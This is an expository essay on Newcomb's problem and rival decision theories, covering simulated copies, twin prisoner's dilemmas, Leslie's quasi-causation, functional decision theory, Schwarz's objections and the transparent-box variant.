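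However, a zombie copy would go through the same steps. It would produce the thought "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation", take both boxes, and cause the predictor to leave the opaque box empty. The real player's reasoning would be sound, but she would get only $1,000. A two-boxer can accept this, as she does in the ordinary problem. But the rational choice would then depend on whether computers can have experiences, even though the answer would not affect what the player or the copy did, or how much money the player received.

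Few people are certain that functionalism is false, and a player may also be unsure whether the predictor simulates people at all. Let s be the probability she assigns, before she faces the boxes, to the predictor running a conscious copy of her. Once she faces them, the probability she should assign to being the copy depends on a dispute about self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable individuals you are.

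The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the earlier waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should still give heads a probability of 1/2. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. Neal considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive.

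If the player reasons like someone who answers 1/2 to the Sleeping Beauty problem, she keeps the probability of a simulation at s and splits it equally between being the player and being the copy. Her probability of being the copy is then s/2, and CDT favours one box if s is above about 0.2%. If she reasons like someone who answers 1/3, she gives more weight to the possibility that there are two of her. Her probability of being the copy is then s/(1 + s), and the cutoff is exactly 0.1%. Above this second cutoff, always taking one box also makes more money on average than always taking both, because it costs $1,000 every time and brings in $1 million whenever the predictor has simulated her.

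So the dispute over Sleeping Beauty hardly affects what the player should do, given these prizes. Evidence about whether she is the real player or the simulated one could matter much more. A pinch or a clock on the wall would not provide any, because the simulated player would feel the same pinch and see the same time. Seeing money in the box might, which leads to a separate problem in which the player can see what both boxes contain.

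### A copy that does not care

The predictor will presumably switch off the simulation soon after the copy chooses, so the copy will never spend any of the money. Aaronson's argument assumes that the copy still wants the real player to be rich. He describes the two as "tethered together", with common interests. Neal's calculation depends on the same assumption, because every figure in the table is an amount that the real player receives.

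If the copy cares only about itself, its choice does not change the payoffs in the last two columns. The player should then choose as if she were certain that she was the real one. As in the ordinary problem, CDT favours two boxes, here by ½ × $1,000 = $500, and EDT favours one. A good copy of a selfish CDT follower will reason the same way and take both boxes, so the player will find the opaque box empty.

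A little concern for the real player is enough to change CDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be the player or the copy and, if she is the copy, values each dollar the real player receives at k dollars. CDT then favours one box if ½ × k × 1,000,000 is greater than ½ × 1,000, so k only has to be above 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar.

Neal doubts that complete indifference makes sense. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" and not about people very like her would have no reason to care about her own future. This is not entirely convincing, since most people care about their future selves because they expect to become them, and the copy will not become the player. His 2006 paper has a better answer for the sceptic. If the player had intended all along to give the money to a worthy charity,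 the copy will want the charity to have it too, so neither has to care about the other.

A reader of Aaronson's lecture notes asked what the simulated player would find when it opened the box. Aaronson answered that it doesn't matter, since the simulated player still aims to enrich the real one and might vanish after choosing. But he noticed that this conflicts with an answer he had discussed to Elga's Dr Evil puzzle. Dr Evil, safe on his moon base, learns that his enemies have made a perfect replica of him and will punish it unless it surrenders. He can't be sure that he isn't the replica, so he may decide to surrender to save himself. This makes sense only if a replica cares about its own fate, and Aaronson had assumed the opposite about the simulated player.

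Aaronson suggested that the puzzles differ in how much they specify. Elga specifies what will happen to the replica, while Newcomb's problem leaves open what happens to the simulated player. It might receive the same reward as the real player, the opposite one, or nothing. Because its interests are unknown, he thought it reasonable to consider only the real player's winnings. That rule works when the copy's fate is unspecified, but if the predictor announced that he would torment any copy that took one box, a player who might be the copy could no longer ignore what might happen to her.

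### Three simulations

A predictor whose simulations are a little unreliable might run several and go with the majority. Neal considers a case with three, in which the player knows this and can choose at random. Let p be the probability with which each of the four individuals takes one box, and q the probability that at least two of the three copies do:

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real player's average winnings are 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). They are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000 and p is close to 1, so p is about 0.99983. Each individual takes both boxes about once in 6,000 plays. The predictor almost always puts in the million, because a single copy that takes both boxes is outvoted, and the real player occasionally gets the extra thousand. On average she wins $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if all four always took one box.

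Neal checks that this would also look right to someone who is making the choice. She has one chance in four of being the real player and three in four of being a copy. If she is a copy, her choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So the gain from taking one box is

−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero at the same value of p, so she has no reason to regret either outcome of her randomising. At a slightly higher p, taking both boxes would look better to her, and at a slightly lower p, taking one box would, so she would return to the same value.

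Neal thinks the eight cents show that the player and her copies are not a single person who necessarily makes the same choice each time. If all four had to act alike, they could never win more than a million. The example shows that their acts can differ, but Neal also assumes that when one of them chooses a value of p, she expects the others to choose the same value. Someone who thinks they share a decision can therefore say that they share the choice of p and then each roll their own dice.

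The formula is negative when p is close to 0 as well as when p is close to 1, and the case near 0 is less favourable to CDT. If the player is almost certain that the other three will take both boxes, her own choice is very unlikely to affect the majority, so she does the same to avoid the possible loss of $1,000. All four can therefore take both boxes, each for good causal reasons, and leave the real player with $1,000. This can't happen with a single simulation, because that copy always determines what goes into the box. It also wouldn't happen if the player thought of herself as choosing p for all four at once, which is close to the idea behind functional decision theory.

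### Prediction from group statistics

When the predictor relies on statistics about groups, the player cannot be a simulated copy, so Neal still takes both boxes. To make this easier to accept, he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor does not study individual players.

The predictor estimates what proportion of the adults in Toronto would take one box. If it is more than half, he puts the million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise he puts it in nobody's. A player learns that the proportion is either 80% or 20%, but not which. She thinks that the two are equally likely and that she is a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do, and so that the million is there, is

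(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Likewise, if she takes both boxes, the box is empty with probability 0.8. EDT therefore favours taking one box, as it would with a predictor who had studied her personally and was right 80% of the time.

But the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" is weak in Toronto, because either everybody finds a million in the opaque box or nobody does, and in both cases two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. A one-boxer could reply by comparing cities. If half of all cities were 80% one-boxers and the other half 20%, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers would live in cities where the boxes are full. But a player can't move to another city by declining the $1,000, which is why Neal's example is persuasive.

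Neal then returns to individual predictions, with the example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in diet, church and reading, and probably also in how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and may be using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. A player doesn't know which of these matter, or why. But Neal thinks she should still take both boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the link between her choice and the prediction.

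Sometimes a player knows enough to work out the prediction. In a story by Viger and colleagues, who favour one-boxing, a philosophy student on a game show takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and wins only the thousand. The oracle had asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and her classmates had just scoffed at a contestant who took one box. Neal points out that she could have inferred from this, before choosing, that the opaque box was empty, so she was right to take both.

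People find one-boxing most appealing when the predictor is almost never wrong, and they often treat this appeal as support for EDT. Neal argues that if such accuracy requires conscious simulations, CDT also favours one box in those cases, so the appeal of one-boxing no longer counts against CDT. Neal thinks causal reasoning is plainly right when the predictor is less accurate.

This division may leave out a predictor who models the steps of a player's argument about the boxes closely enough to be right nearly every time, without recreating her memories or experiences. He would not be relying on her height or her church, but he also would not be creating a conscious copy that she might be. Such a model might be enough to predict a player whose mind is hard to change. Neal would presumably say she should take both boxes, since her choice would not affect the prediction.

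### Automata and digital players

The simulation argument does not obviously need a conscious player. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* applies it to an automaton in a deterministic box. The automaton is programmed to get as many puppies as it can from two small boxes, A and B. Box B always holds one puppy. Box A holds three if the predictor expects the automaton to open only A, and one if the predictor expects it to open both. So the automaton gets three puppies by opening only A and two by opening both.

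The predictor predicts the choice by running a simulated automaton, whose own choice determines how many puppies go into box A. The simulated and real automata have the same program and the same information. Neither can know which one it is, because their information would then differ and the simulation would be imperfect. The simulated automaton must allow that the boxes may still be empty and that its own choice will fill them, so it opens only box A. The real automaton reasons the same way and also opens only box A.

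This account leaves open what probability an automaton should assign to being the simulation, and that probability matters more with puppies than it did with dollars. Opening only A loses one puppy if the automaton is the real one and adds two if it is the simulation. By the causal calculation, it should open only A if its probability of being the simulation is above 1/3. It would therefore open only A at even odds, but both boxes if it thought the chance was one in four.

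The account also implies that the simulated player makes the decision. It treats free will as the capacity to create knowledge, here the knowledge of which box to open. Nobody can have that knowledge before someone creates it, so a predictor can predict a free person only by running a simulation that creates it first. The simulated person's choice is as creative and unpredictable as any other, and it determines both what goes into the boxes and what the real person will do. The real player's deliberation then repeats a choice that has already been made. This may not reassure people who care about their own freedom, since the free choice occurs in a simulation that the predictor may delete a moment later.

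Neal notes that a predictor could copy some players exactly. If the player is an AI running on an ordinary digital computer, the predictor can duplicate its state, run the duplicate in an identical artificial environment on a faster machine, and know for certain what it will choose. Neal finds this problem interesting but distinguishes it from Newcomb's problem, which is about what human beings should do, and he does not assume that the right choice is the same in both.

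One of his reasons is that it's unclear how many conscious beings there would be. If two computers running the same program with the same inputs produce two beings, then perhaps a single computer that performs every operation twice, to guard against errors, also produces two. If they produce only one, it seems strange that a barely perceptible change of colour in one environment would turn it into two. If the program were a single being wherever it ran, it could not wonder whether it was the player or the copy, and CDT's calculation could not include a probability of being the copy. The program's output would still determine both what the predictor put in the box and which boxes the player took.

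## Identical programs in separate rooms

Two computers running the same program can face something very like Newcomb's problem without a predictor. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, asks you to imagine that you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and give both of you exactly the same inputs, such as a simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you must either send the other a million dollars ("cooperate") or take a thousand dollars for yourself ("defect"). You receive:

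| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with your twin's choice in place of the prediction, and Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Two-boxers usually excuse ending up poor by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. They can't say that here, because your twin is just facing the same choice as you and isn't studying you or rewarding anyone.

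### Each twin decides for itself

CDT recommends defecting because you cannot affect what your twin does. The rooms can be so far apart that no signal could reach your twin in time. As with taking both boxes, defecting is worth $1,000 more however likely you think your twin is to cooperate. Your twin reasons the same way, so you both defect and get $1,000 each. Being unsure which player you are helped when a predictor simulated the player, but it doesn't help here because each twin cares only about its own money.

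Carlsmith objects that CDT compares amounts you should not expect to get. If you are 99% confident that your twin will defect, then under CDT cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. Yet you know that if you cooperate, you will get $1 million. A follower of CDT can reply that the $10,000 is an average over what her twin might do, not a forecast. But as in Suzie's bet, she knows that half of the outcomes in the average cannot happen.

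The whiteboard example shows why you seem to control your twin. If you want a sentence to appear on the distant board, you only have to write it on your board. You couldn't make the boards differ even for ten million dollars, because your twin would try the same thing at the same moment. So one twin cannot cooperate while the other defects, and you are choosing between a million dollars if you cooperate and a thousand if you defect. Carlsmith finds this choice much clearer than the one in Newcomb's problem.

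You and your copy each control what the other writes. If you write "hello from your copy" on your own board, you will step back and see a greeting from your copy. Carlsmith concludes that neither twin is the other's puppet, since each can write whatever it likes.

He traces the oddity to compatibilism and compares it to the relation between Suzie's hand and the ancient past in Ahmed's bet. Suppose the authorities copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. You can't change the state you were in on Monday, but you could later find an untouched record of it, run it forward, and watch the copy press the same button you did.

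A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept all of this and still deny that either twin controls the other's choice, since two accurate clocks strike noon together without either making the other strike. But unlike clocks, the twins compare outcomes before they act, and the dispute is about whether each twin's comparison should include what the other will do.

### Ensuring without causing

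Under evidential decision theory (EDT), your choice is evidence of your twin's. Since the evidence is perfect, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. If your twin matched your choice only with probability r, the calculation would be the same as in Newcomb's problem, and EDT would favour cooperating whenever r was above 0.5005.

The philosopher John Leslie thought that an agent's choice could be more than evidence of what its double does. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), he imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes his hand against it and feels flesh, because the universe is symmetrical and deterministic and he is touching his double. If he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills one too. Leslie grants that he does not cause the second death, since the double's own arm throws the second stone, but says he can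 ensure it by throwing his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" the death. He can do it because the two have similar natures, and the double quasi-causes Leslie's throw in the same way.

Leslie then imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica of himself, which he can see on a screen. He gains a million minutes of freedom if both press DON'T, and a thousand if both press CONFESS. Pressing CONFESS gains him a thousand extra minutes whatever the replica does. He tests the replica by waving his arms and pretending to blow his nose while darting a hand towards CONFESS, and it matches him every time. He thinks it would be absurd to press CONFESS after that.

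Leslie replies to the dominance argument by replacing the replica with an actor who is trying to imitate him. CONFESS still looks better in each column of the same four-outcome table, but nobody should rely on the table, because Leslie's choice now causes the actor's. A defender of CDT will agree about the actor and say that dominance applies only where the agent's act does not cause the other's choice, as with the replica. Leslie's argument therefore depends on the claim that ensuring an outcome is as good as causing it. In his example, someone who wants a chicken's neck wrung in the other half of the universe can always ensure it by wringing one in their own half.

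Reliability cannot be enough, though, because a gene can also reliably accompany a choice. Leslie deals with this by limiting quasi-causation to behaviour. If a gene produced both smoking and a disease, your smoking might quasi-cause your identical twin to smoke, but it would not quasi-cause either of you to have the gene or the disease. A simple follower of EDT, by contrast, would count the evidence of having the gene as a reason not to smoke. But Leslie says little about why a choice should quasi-cause another person's behaviour and not the causes of that behaviour.

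### One calculation on two screens

Leslie's doubles are still two deciders, each with some control over the other. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) replaces them with a single decider. He starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to compute 678 × 987. You have inspected them and know that they work. A reliable source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think these are equally likely. You might bet on either number appearing on either screen, but you would pay almost nothing for a bet that the screens will differ.

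An ordinary causal model has trouble representing this. If you knew everything about the starting conditions of two dice, you would learn nothing more about one by seeing how the other landed. With the calculators, you know all the relevant physical facts but can still learn what to expect on one screen by looking at the other, because you don't know a fact of arithmetic, the answer to the sum. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for that answer, with an arrow to each screen. He warns that the arrows describe how our uncertainty behaves, and do not mean that a number outside the physical world lights up the screens.

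Yudkowsky treats an agent's decision as the result of a calculation, which every faithful copy of the agent also produces. In timeless decision theory, the calculation works out how good the world would be for each result it might have, then returns the result that would make the world best. In his view, a follower of causal decision theory who imagines cooperating while her twin defects is like someone who imagines that 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. His own agent also considers results that the calculation will never have, but it doesn't know which ones until it finishes deliberating.

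### How functional decision theory works

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares turned this idea into FDT. They define a decision function as a fixed set of rules that selects an act based on beliefs and goals. When two systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Coincidental similarity isn't subjunctive dependence, so if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

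The agent has a model with two parts. One gives the probabilities of various facts, and the other is a graph with arrows showing which facts depend on which. Each theory then selects the act *a* with the highest expected value, E(V), but calculates it differently:

EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT: E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

"Obs = x" means that the agent has observed x. To "do" something to a variable is to set its value by hand, as Sjölander does with the player's choice, and recalculate only the variables further along the arrows. F(x) is short for FDT(P, G, x), Yudkowsky and Soares's variable for what the decision function returns given the probabilities P, the graph G and the observation x. The model therefore includes a variable defined in terms of the model itself. This is harmless because the agent only has to include a variable for the result in her model,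 and doesn't have to know its value in advance.

So a follower of CDT sets what her body does, while a follower of FDT sets what her decision function returns. A follower of CDT also updates her probabilities on what she has seen, whereas for a follower of FDT the observation determines which of the function's outputs she sets. This second difference doesn't matter for Carlsmith's twins, because they see the same things.

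The graph for the twins has two paths:

decision function → your act → your payoff

decision function → your twin's act → your payoff

If you set the function to "cooperate", both twins cooperate and you get $1,000,000. If you set it to "defect", both defect and you get $1,000. You never consider a mixed outcome, because one variable controls both acts. FDT therefore recommends cooperating, even though each twin is entirely selfish.

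For Newcomb's problem, the graph is:

decision function → act → payoff

decision function → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the second path has a 1% chance of error. Setting the function's output to each choice in turn then gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. CDT sets only the act, which leaves the second path unchanged, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

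The predictor can be part of this graph without running the player's decision function. A mental picture of the function or some notes on paper may be enough, just as two calculators of different designs can do the same sum. FDT therefore recommends taking one box even if the predictor follows the steps of the player's argument without creating a conscious copy of the player. CDT's reason for taking one box, that the player might be the copy, does not apply in that case.

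A follower of FDT who knows that she will take one box can be 99% sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to switch and take both, because to evaluate the switch she has to suppose that her function returns "two boxes", and on that supposition the box is probably empty.

### A predictor and a gene

EDT and FDT disagree about cases like Leslie's smoker. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. The death rates are:

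| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Suppose 95% of those who chew gum have the gene and only 5% of those who don't. Then about 85% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of non-chewers. Someone who follows simple EDT and doesn't know whether she has the gene will avoid gum, even though chewing it would lower her risk either way.

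In the FDT graph, one arrow runs from the decision function to the act, and another from the act to the abscesses. Arrows also run from the gene to the abscesses and to the inclination to chew, but none runs from the decision function to the gene. If she sets the function to "chew", her probability of having the gene stays the same and her risk of dying falls by three or ten percentage points, so she chews.

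The predictor differs from the gene because she works out what the function will return. If it returned something else, a good predictor would have guessed something else. The gene involves no such prediction. Yudkowsky supports the distinction with a test that a follower of CDT should accept. Given the chance in advance, a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box, because that would lead the predictor to fill it, but she would not bind herself to avoid gum, because that would not remove the gene. A two-boxer can give the usual reply that what was worth doing before the prediction is no guide to what to do once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

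The case is not very strong evidence against EDT. If everyone who read about the gene reasoned well, they would all chew, and chewing would no longer indicate who had the gene. The correlation holds only if other people decide differently from the agent without her knowing it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this about a similar problem with smoking, and recommend that philosophers abandon that problem.

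The distinction also means that FDT does not favour one box against every successful predictor. If a predictor relied on church membership lists, as in Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians, a different decision would not change the lists, and FDT would seem to recommend both boxes. The right choice is less clear if the predictor reads a gene that affects how people reason about the boxes. The answer depends on the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing one. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

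### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed an earlier version of the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his criticisms. *On Functional Decision Theory* begins with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people will keep quiet for $1. You will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

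Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing with a calculation. In their version, the blackmailer asks for $1,000, exposure costs $1,000,000, and she makes threats only if she expects payment. Someone who always pays loses $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens people who refuse with probability e, someone who always refuses loses e × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than $1,000 as long as e is below 0.1%. This is a good reason to be known as someone who refuses, but it will not convince Schwarz, who thinks how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

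For the same reason, they disagree about how to measure success. Schwarz accepts that, averaged over a population, selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT. But he prefers to compare the theories' results in a given decision problem, however it arose. By that standard, the defector is $1,000 ahead whatever her twin does. In the case of Carlsmith's twins, however, this standard credits defectors with outcomes that never occur. A CDT follower's perfect twin never cooperates, so every CDT follower leaves with $1,000.

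Another of his examples, Procreation, puts one of the "twins" in the past. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and his life is much worse than a CDT follower's would be in his place.

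A reader objected that the story cannot get started, because each father in the line would have needed the same reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant fathers and sons whose choices probably, but not certainly, match. A better objection is that the CDT follower does well here because his father followed FDT, like someone who defects against a cooperating twin. If his father had reasoned as he does, he would probably not have been born. But under FDT, a living man should still make himself miserable for the sake of an existence he already has.

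Schwarz also asks why FDT requires agents to suppose something mathematically impossible. A fixed function returns only one result for given inputs, so every other result the agent considers is impossible, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility. He suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. Some possible agents choose one act and some choose the other, so neither supposition is impossible.

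Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar approach, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that this doesn't help, because the predictor studied her actual function. For the prediction to change too, she has to suppose that the predictor treated her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

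This reply seems too quick. If the player had always been the kind of agent who takes one box, the predictor would have studied that agent and put in the million, and this is possible. Schwarz's suggestion also gives the sensible answer about gum, since the gene influences what kind of agent someone is, and not the reverse. It works for Carlsmith's twins too, if we suppose that you were already a different kind of agent on Monday, because the copy would have inherited the difference.

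Schwarz's supposition fails when two programs match without a common history. Suppose engineers on a distant planet happen to have written exactly your program, as humans and aliens might independently build calculators. If you had been a different kind of agent, their program would still have been the same, so on Schwarz's supposition you should defect against it. FDT recommends cooperating, since the two programs are just as certain to match as Carlsmith's twins are. Anyone who finds cooperation equally compelling in both cases needs either EDT or the impossible suppositions that FDT uses.

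Schwarz would defect in both. If he were designing agents for a world like ours, he would make them follow CDT and care about others. In Carlsmith's dilemma, a twin who valued each of the other's dollars at more than a tenth of a cent would cooperate for purely causal reasons. Making agents care about others may be a good way to get cooperation, but it changes the twins' goals and leaves open what selfish twins should do. Carlsmith also imagines that the authorities changed the copy's values, so that you want to build utopias and it wants to make paperclips. He would still cooperate if the two choices were correlated closely enough, even though he would not care about paperclips.

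### Copies that differ

Exact twins are rare, and the argument would matter little if it applied only to them. Carlsmith also considers twins who differ because of copying errors, some randomness in the rooms, or hats of different colors. These twins might write different things on their whiteboards and still press the same button. He admits that the sense of control is weaker here, since with exact twins it came from being able to do anything and have your twin do it too. But he thinks a strong correlation between their button choices still matters.

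Leslie takes this furthest, arguing that if confessing while the other prisoner stays silent added only one minute to the million minutes, a prisoner should stay silent as long as the chance of a matching choice was above 0.5000005. He also thinks it makes no difference whether a replica fails 8% of the time because of unsteady electricity or because it is a crude model. But he requires the match to come from a similarity between the two agents. If one person swallows twenty aspirins hoping for a cure and another swallows twenty hoping to die, neither person's act quasi-causes the other's.

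For EDT, only the size of the correlation matters. FDT also requires deciding whether two slightly different agents are computing the same function, which its formula doesn't specify. Strictly, changing what an agent believes, wants or sees changes the inputs to F(x) and so creates a different variable. Yudkowsky argues that many of these differences are irrelevant. A predictor could simulate Andy in rooms of every colour except green, find that 999 in 1,000 simulations take one box, and confidently predict that the real Andy will do the same in a green room. This works only if Andy doesn't know that a green room means he is the real one. When a prediction is probable but not certain, Yudkowsky adds an arrow from the agent's calculation to the predictor's estimate, with some chance of error, but calls this solution somewhat ad hoc.

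A difference between the twins can also give one of them a reason to act differently. Carlsmith supposes that a light comes on in your room to tell you that your twin has already chosen. Your twin saw no light. Some people would cooperate if they saw no light but defect if they saw one, reasoning that their twin's choice was already made. So your cooperating after seeing the light may no longer make it likely that your twin cooperated without seeing one.

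In the cases so far, agents do well by acting alike. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they all follow FDT and know it, they all vote. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a case where acting alike works badly. In it, 1,000 identical deterministic agents cannot communicate, and each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not gets $1,000,000, but volunteers get nothing.

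If all 1,000 see the same things, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none does and they get nothing. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend not volunteering. With a source of randomness, their best strategy would be to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7% each, which would earn them about $992,000 each on average.

loops then gives each agent a serial number from 1 to 1,000 and tells it which number it has. The payoffs stay the same, but the agents can now act differently. CDT and EDT still recommend not volunteering, because an agent that volunteers always loses $1 and one that doesn't never loses anything. FDT in the form given above probably agrees, since each number is a different observation and so selects a different variable. loops finds this unclear, and Schwarz had raised the general difficulty: when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, may we hold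 fixed its answers to others?

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an act for every observation it might make. They set this version aside in their paper because it matters only in problems with several agents, such as this one. An agent that chooses a policy before considering its own number will look for one under which exactly one agent volunteers. The average payoff is then about $999,000, roughly $7,000 more than the agents could get by randomising.

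There are 1,000 equally good policies of this kind, one for each possible volunteer, and FDT does not specify how to choose among them. The agents succeed only because they run the same program and so break the tie in the same way. If half of them picked number 1 and half picked number 2, number 1 might be waiting for number 2 to volunteer while number 2 waited for number 1, and nobody would get anything. So two agents can both follow FDT and still fail to coordinate if they differ in a detail that the theory leaves open.

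The agent whose number comes up pays $1 and gets nothing, while the other 999 become millionaires. That agent would have agreed to the policy before learning its number. But as loops points out, an agent that already knew its number and knew the tie would go against it would not want to start following FDT.

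## Boxes whose contents the player can see

An agent that already knows its serial number can see that the group's policy will cost it a dollar. A player in Newcomb's problem would be in a similar position if both boxes were transparent, because she would know before choosing whether the million was there and how much each choice would pay.

A transparent box also shows the player the prediction, so she can defy it. Suppose the predictor tries to put the million in the large box if and only if she will take that box alone. If she takes both boxes when she sees the million, and only the large box when it is empty, she will make the prediction wrong either way.

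Drescher avoids this by having the predictor simulate only one situation, in which the player sees a million in the large box. The predictor puts a million in the real box if the simulated player takes that box alone, and leaves it empty if she takes both. The contrary player takes both in the simulation, so she finds the real large box empty, takes only that box, and gets nothing. The prediction is still correct, because it was only about what she would do if she saw the million.

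### Who can be looking at the million

If the predictor's simulations are perfect, what each individual sees depends on what the player does when the million is in view:

| On seeing the million, she | The simulated copy sees | The real player sees |
|---|---|---|
| takes it alone | the million | the million |
| takes both boxes | the million | an empty box |

A committed two-boxer who sees the million must be the simulated copy, while a committed one-boxer who sees it could be either the copy or the real player. Anyone who sees an empty box is the real player, because the predictor never simulates a player seeing one.

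If the player might be the copy, she can't assume that the million is already in the real box, which is the two-boxer's usual reason for taking both. If she is the copy, the predictor has not yet filled the real box, and he will leave it empty if she takes both. She therefore has a causal reason to take only the million, as long as she cares how much the real player wins.

If she changes her mind, she can no longer infer that she is the copy, but CDT favours leaving the $1,000 as long as her chance of being the copy is above 0.1%. Leaving it costs her $1,000 if she is real. If she is the copy, it gains at least $999,000 for the real player, who would otherwise get at most $1,000. Neal's calculation for an opaque box also requires only a small chance of being the copy.

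A follower of CDT who sees what looks like a million dollars can still decide to take only one box if she is unsure whether she is the simulation. In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* (2022), Dawn Drescher argues that this uncertainty would lead followers of both CDT and EDT to take one box, but is not sure they would realise that the player and the simulation choose alike.

### When the large box is empty

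Under Gary Drescher's rule, CDT, EDT and FDT agree that a player who finds the large box empty should take the $1,000. She must be the real player, and the prediction depended only on what she would do if both boxes were full. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that she can take the money freely.

The answer changes if the predictor also considers how she would respond to an empty box. Dawn Drescher distinguishes four policies. A one-boxer always takes the large box alone, and a two-boxer always takes both. A "conformist" takes the large box alone if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. A "rebel", like the contrary player above, does the opposite. With a perfect predictor, they win these amounts:

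| | He simulates only a full box | He simulates only an empty box | He simulates both, and fills the box only if she takes it alone each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Under the rule in the last column, no real one-boxer sees an empty box if the predictor never errs. A one-boxer who sees one must be a simulated copy. Her choice looks absurd, because she takes the empty box and leaves $1,000 behind, but it helps persuade the predictor to fill the real box.

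A player who doesn't know whether she is the copy can reason about an empty box much as she did about a full one, with the same 0.1% cutoff. With two simulations and one real player, Dawn Drescher puts the chance of being simulated at two in three before the player looks at the boxes. However, leaving the $1,000 when the other box is empty helps only if she would also leave it when that box is full. Otherwise she fails the predictor's other test, and he leaves the real box empty whatever she does on seeing an empty one.

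Suppose the predictor follows the same rule but gets the contents wrong for one player in 100. One-boxers then average $990,000 and conformists $10,990, but one in 100 one-boxers faces a real empty box, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. If she knows she is real, she should take the $1,000 according to CDT and EDT, but leave it according to FDT, because someone who would take it would probably have found an empty box anyway.

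The rebel does best if the predictor simulates only how she would respond to an empty box, because the predictor then never checks what she would do on seeing the million. In that case, a follower of FDT would take both boxes on seeing the million. FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 beside a visible million only when the prediction depends on what the player does when she sees the million.

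### Leaving $1,000 beside a visible million

Gary Drescher's argument for leaving the $1,000 has the same structure as his argument about the raised hand, and it does not rely on the player being unsure who she is. The predictor filled the large box if and only if the earlier state of the world was one that leads her to take only the million when she sees it. So if she were to take both boxes, the large box would be empty, even though it is in fact full and nothing she does can change that. Drescher concedes that this is too counterintuitive to establish in a brief talk.

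In the original problem, a one-boxer gives up $1,000 in the hope of finding a million. Here she has already found it, so she seems to be paying for something that is settled. As Schwarz sets out the causal reasoning, she would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. EDT agrees with CDT, because once she can see the million, leaving the $1,000 is no further evidence that it is there. (This assumes that the predictor has at least a tiny chance of error, so that taking both does not have a probability of zero.)

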